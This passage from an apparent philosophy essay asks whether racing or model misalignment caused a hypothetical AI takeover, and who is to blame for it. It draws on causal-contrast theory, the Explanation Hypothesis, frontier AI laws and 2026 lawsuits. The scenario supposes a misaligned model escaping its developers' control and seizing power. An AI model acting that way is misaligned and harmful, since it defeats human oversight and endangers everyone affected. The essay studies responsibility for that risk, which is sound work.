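If the company had a duty not to build such a system, neither racing nor misalignment is the selected cause. A company that worked slowly and tested everything would have breached this duty too. If "such a system" means any system powerful enough to take over, the company had to build something weaker. If it means a system that its developers can't control, the company could have met the duty by building an equally powerful system they could control, and misalignment is again relevant to selecting the cause.

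The company might reply that if it had not built the system, a rival would have. Taken literally, Schaffer's question supports this defence when the rival's system would have been just as dangerous, because the victims would have been no better off. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when one sufficient cause pre-empts another, courts hold the person behind the cause that actually operated liable. The contrast chosen by the duty must therefore be supplemented to handle backup causes, just as the but-for test must.

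### Where the duties come from

Some of these duties are already partly in law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. These requirements are close to the testing duty, but they also cover reducing risks, which partly closes the gap in that duty's wording.

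California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. If a company's only breach is failing to publish, the contrast is the same hurried release with a document on the company's website. The takeover would still have happened, so the breach did not cause it. If the company fails to follow its framework, the contrast is a release that did follow it, so whether the breach caused the takeover depends on what the company chose to write in the framework.

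Competition can affect the safety commitments a company writes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before the company released models with certain dangerous capabilities. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under a clause like this, a rival's carelessness may tempt the company to breach its duty, but it may also change the duty so that a release that would have been a breach is allowed.

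After a takeover, there might be no court to decide who was liable. Several lawsuits in 2026 asked judges to impose duties in advance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes three requests that correspond roughly to the three duties. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which resembles the testing duty. In October, eight states sought an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they were aligned with human values. In November, a group of nonprofits asked for a halt to developing the most advanced models.

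The nonprofits, which include Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also allege a public nuisance. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The contrast is therefore between building the next system, however carefully, and not building it.

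The complaint's list of unlawful practices is more mixed. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the list includes developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. A company could avoid the last two by deploying a system it can control. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response, so the complaint shows only what duties the plaintiffs think the companies have.

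Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also alleges that the companies know that their systems do not consistently act as intended and that there is no reliable way to control them. If that is true, a company could hardly say after a takeover that it did not know a model might be misaligned. It might still say that it did not know about the fault in the particular model that took over.

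In the complaint, the plaintiffs also reject the excuse that somebody will build these systems anyway, writing that no other industry may treat developing unsafe products "as inevitable". For a single company, though, the excuse has some basis in fact, because its restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on. That may be why the plaintiffs sued several companies at once.

Companies that try to slow down together face a different legal risk. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over a public agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally restrained competition. If they are right, a slowdown agreed between rivals is illegal, so it can't be the lawful alternative in Schaffer's test. That would not excuse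 a company for skipping its own tests. The company could also have asked for regulation, which the plaintiffs say they do not oppose, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### When pressure and ignorance excuse

Moral blame is less formal than legal liability, and it may depend more directly on how we explain what happened. Björnsson and Persson, in *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility*, propose that when people judge who is responsible for something, they are making a kind of explanatory judgement. Their "Explanation Hypothesis" concerns a person's motives in a broad sense, including values, priorities and habits. People hold someone responsible for an outcome to the extent that they believe three things:

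1. Motives of this kind commonly help to explain outcomes of this kind.
2. Motives of this kind tend to respond in the right way when people are held responsible.
3. This person's motives are a significant part of the explanation of this outcome.

The third condition involves causal selection. An explanation is significant if it interests us and stands out from what we take for granted. When a smoke alarm goes off, we normally explain it by citing the smoke, not the battery. But if we had expected the smoke and thought the alarm had no battery, we would cite the battery.

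This helps explain why threats excuse people. Suppose robbers make a bank clerk hand over money. If they threaten only to dump rotten vegetables on the clerk's car, the clerk's priorities seem to explain the loss. If they threaten to kill the clerk and some customers, almost anyone would hand over the money, so the clerk's priorities explain little and we blame the robbers.

Competitive pressure could be like either threat. We will tend to explain the takeover by the pressure if almost any managers would have skipped the tests, but by this company's priorities if other companies under the same pressure did their tests. "Competition made them hurry" and "they cared more about market share than safety" both explain why the company did not stage the release, but the second invites much more blame. So the choice of foil does not by itself determine whom we blame.

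The point of view matters too. If we imagine being the clerk and deciding what to do, the threat is part of the situation, and the clerk's choice seems to decide the outcome. Managers choosing a release date are likewise wrong to think only about how a historian might explain their behaviour, because they have to take the competition as given and decide whether to run the tests.

A lack of control excuses people only if they did not bring it on themselves. We don't blame a driver who crashes because of a sudden brain haemorrhage, but we do blame one who set out knowing that medication had slowed their reflexes. Similarly, managers may have had little choice about the release date by the final week because they had already promised it to investors. We can then ask whether they should have made that promise.

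Ignorance works in much the same way. In another of Björnsson and Persson's examples, a police officer called Linda fails to stop a robbery. She has a good excuse if it happened silently behind her back, but not if she missed it because she was listening to the dog-racing results on duty. In the base case, the managers did not know about the fault because they had skipped the tests that would have found it, so they are closer to Linda in the second version. Björnsson likewise argues in *Explaining (away) the epistemic condition on moral responsibility* that ignorance fails as an excuse exactly when the person should have known better and we can blame them for not knowing.

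An engineer has a better excuse if they followed the best available methods and had no reason to suspect the model was misaligned. Misalignment can therefore be the selected cause even if no one is to blame for it.

The model's aims help to explain the takeover, and it acted on them. But on the Explanation Hypothesis, people would blame the model only if they also thought that aims of this kind respond in the right way to blame. Björnsson and Persson suggest that we give uncertain or qualified answers about whether children and dogs are responsible because children and dogs respond to only some of the ways in which we hold people responsible. People may be similarly unsure about an AI system. People who did blame the model could also blame the company that released it. In the robbery, both the thief and a police officer who watched and did nothing can be responsible, although it is hard to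 focus on both explanations at once.

It is also hard to blame the rivals, because no single one of them may have made a difference. If the company had five close rivals and would still have hurried with four, no rival's haste changed the outcome by itself. Björnsson argues that in cases of collective harm, it is enough that an agent's substandard will played a part in a normal explanation of the outcome. A rival that recklessly contributed to the race could then share the blame, but one that competed carefully would not, because its will was not substandard.

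### Does the blame come first?

According to the Explanation Hypothesis, we blame people because of how we explain what they did. But our explanations may instead depend on whom we already blame. We may first decide that the company had a duty to wait and is to blame for not waiting, and then compare the takeover with a staged release because of that judgement.

Many American lawyers have held a similar view of "proximate cause", the further requirement courts impose after the but-for test. Knobe and Shapiro (2021) report in *Proximate Cause Explained* that the legal realists William Prosser and W. Page Keeton thought "responsible cause" would be a better name for it. Mill's example of the chairman's casting vote suggests the same thing.

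Björnsson and Persson reply to the objection that we have independent reasons to expect the explanations people give. People pick out whatever is surprising even when nobody could be to blame, as with the smoke alarm. This shows that blame is not the only thing guiding our explanations, but it may still guide some of them. Björnsson and Persson's own examples include receptionists who seem more responsible for an outcome when they have broken a rule. Since broken norms affect both explanation and blame, it is hard to tell from such examples which comes first.

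In law, the objection is partly right, because the duty does come before the contrast. But breaching a duty does not by itself make someone blameworthy for the harm. The owners of the *Empire Jamaica* breached their duty, and the court still found that the breach did not cause the crash. That finding depended on what a licensed pilot would have done, which was a question of fact. The company would likewise be cleared of causing the takeover if the tests it skipped would have missed the fault.

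The reasoning becomes circular if we invent the duty afterwards. Suppose nobody had thought companies should delay a release for a year, and then, after a takeover, critics said that this company had a duty to do so simply because a delay would have prevented it. By contrasting the release with a year's delay, they would already be assuming that the company was to blame. This is a good reason to settle what companies must do before anything goes wrong.

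### Choosing a flattering contrast

People who may be to blame have an interest in which contrast is used. The managers will prefer to compare the takeover with the hurried release of an aligned model, because that directs attention to the engineers, while the engineers will prefer a comparison with a staged release. The company as a whole may compare itself with a rival that uses no safeguards, which, on the earlier figures, makes its hurried release seem to have lowered the risk from 0.90 to 0.40.

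Organisations also make choices like these in public arguments. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a letter that warned of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks and called for more government investment to protect hospitals and water systems. The letter implicitly compares defended infrastructure with undefended infrastructure. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses the companies of fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards, and so compares what they do with what they could do. Both comparisons may identify something that would reduce the harm, but only Public Citizen's calls the companies' own conduct into question.

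A contrast can suit the speaker and still be honest. Claims Journal reports that after Florida asked for outside oversight of OpenAI, a spokesperson said the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That suits OpenAI, but it is also reasonable if rivals would otherwise take its place. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models, so the company was not waiting for common rules before it acted.

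"The takeover happened because the model was misaligned" leaves its contrast unstated. With the contrast included, it becomes "The model's misalignment is why there was a takeover rather than a reckless but harmless release." This is true in the base case, but it takes the managers' recklessness for granted, so it is not a complete defence of them. If their duty was to test the model, we should compare what they did with testing it, and on that comparison their decision was a cause of the takeover.

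The same check applies to the company's critics. The claimants in *The Empire Jamaica* needed a foil in which the ship never sailed, although the duty was only to hire a licensed pilot. A critic who says the takeover would not have happened if the company had never built the model may also be using a foil that goes beyond the company's duty. If that duty was only to test the model, the critic has to show that testing would have prevented the takeover, or argue openly that the company had a duty not to build it.
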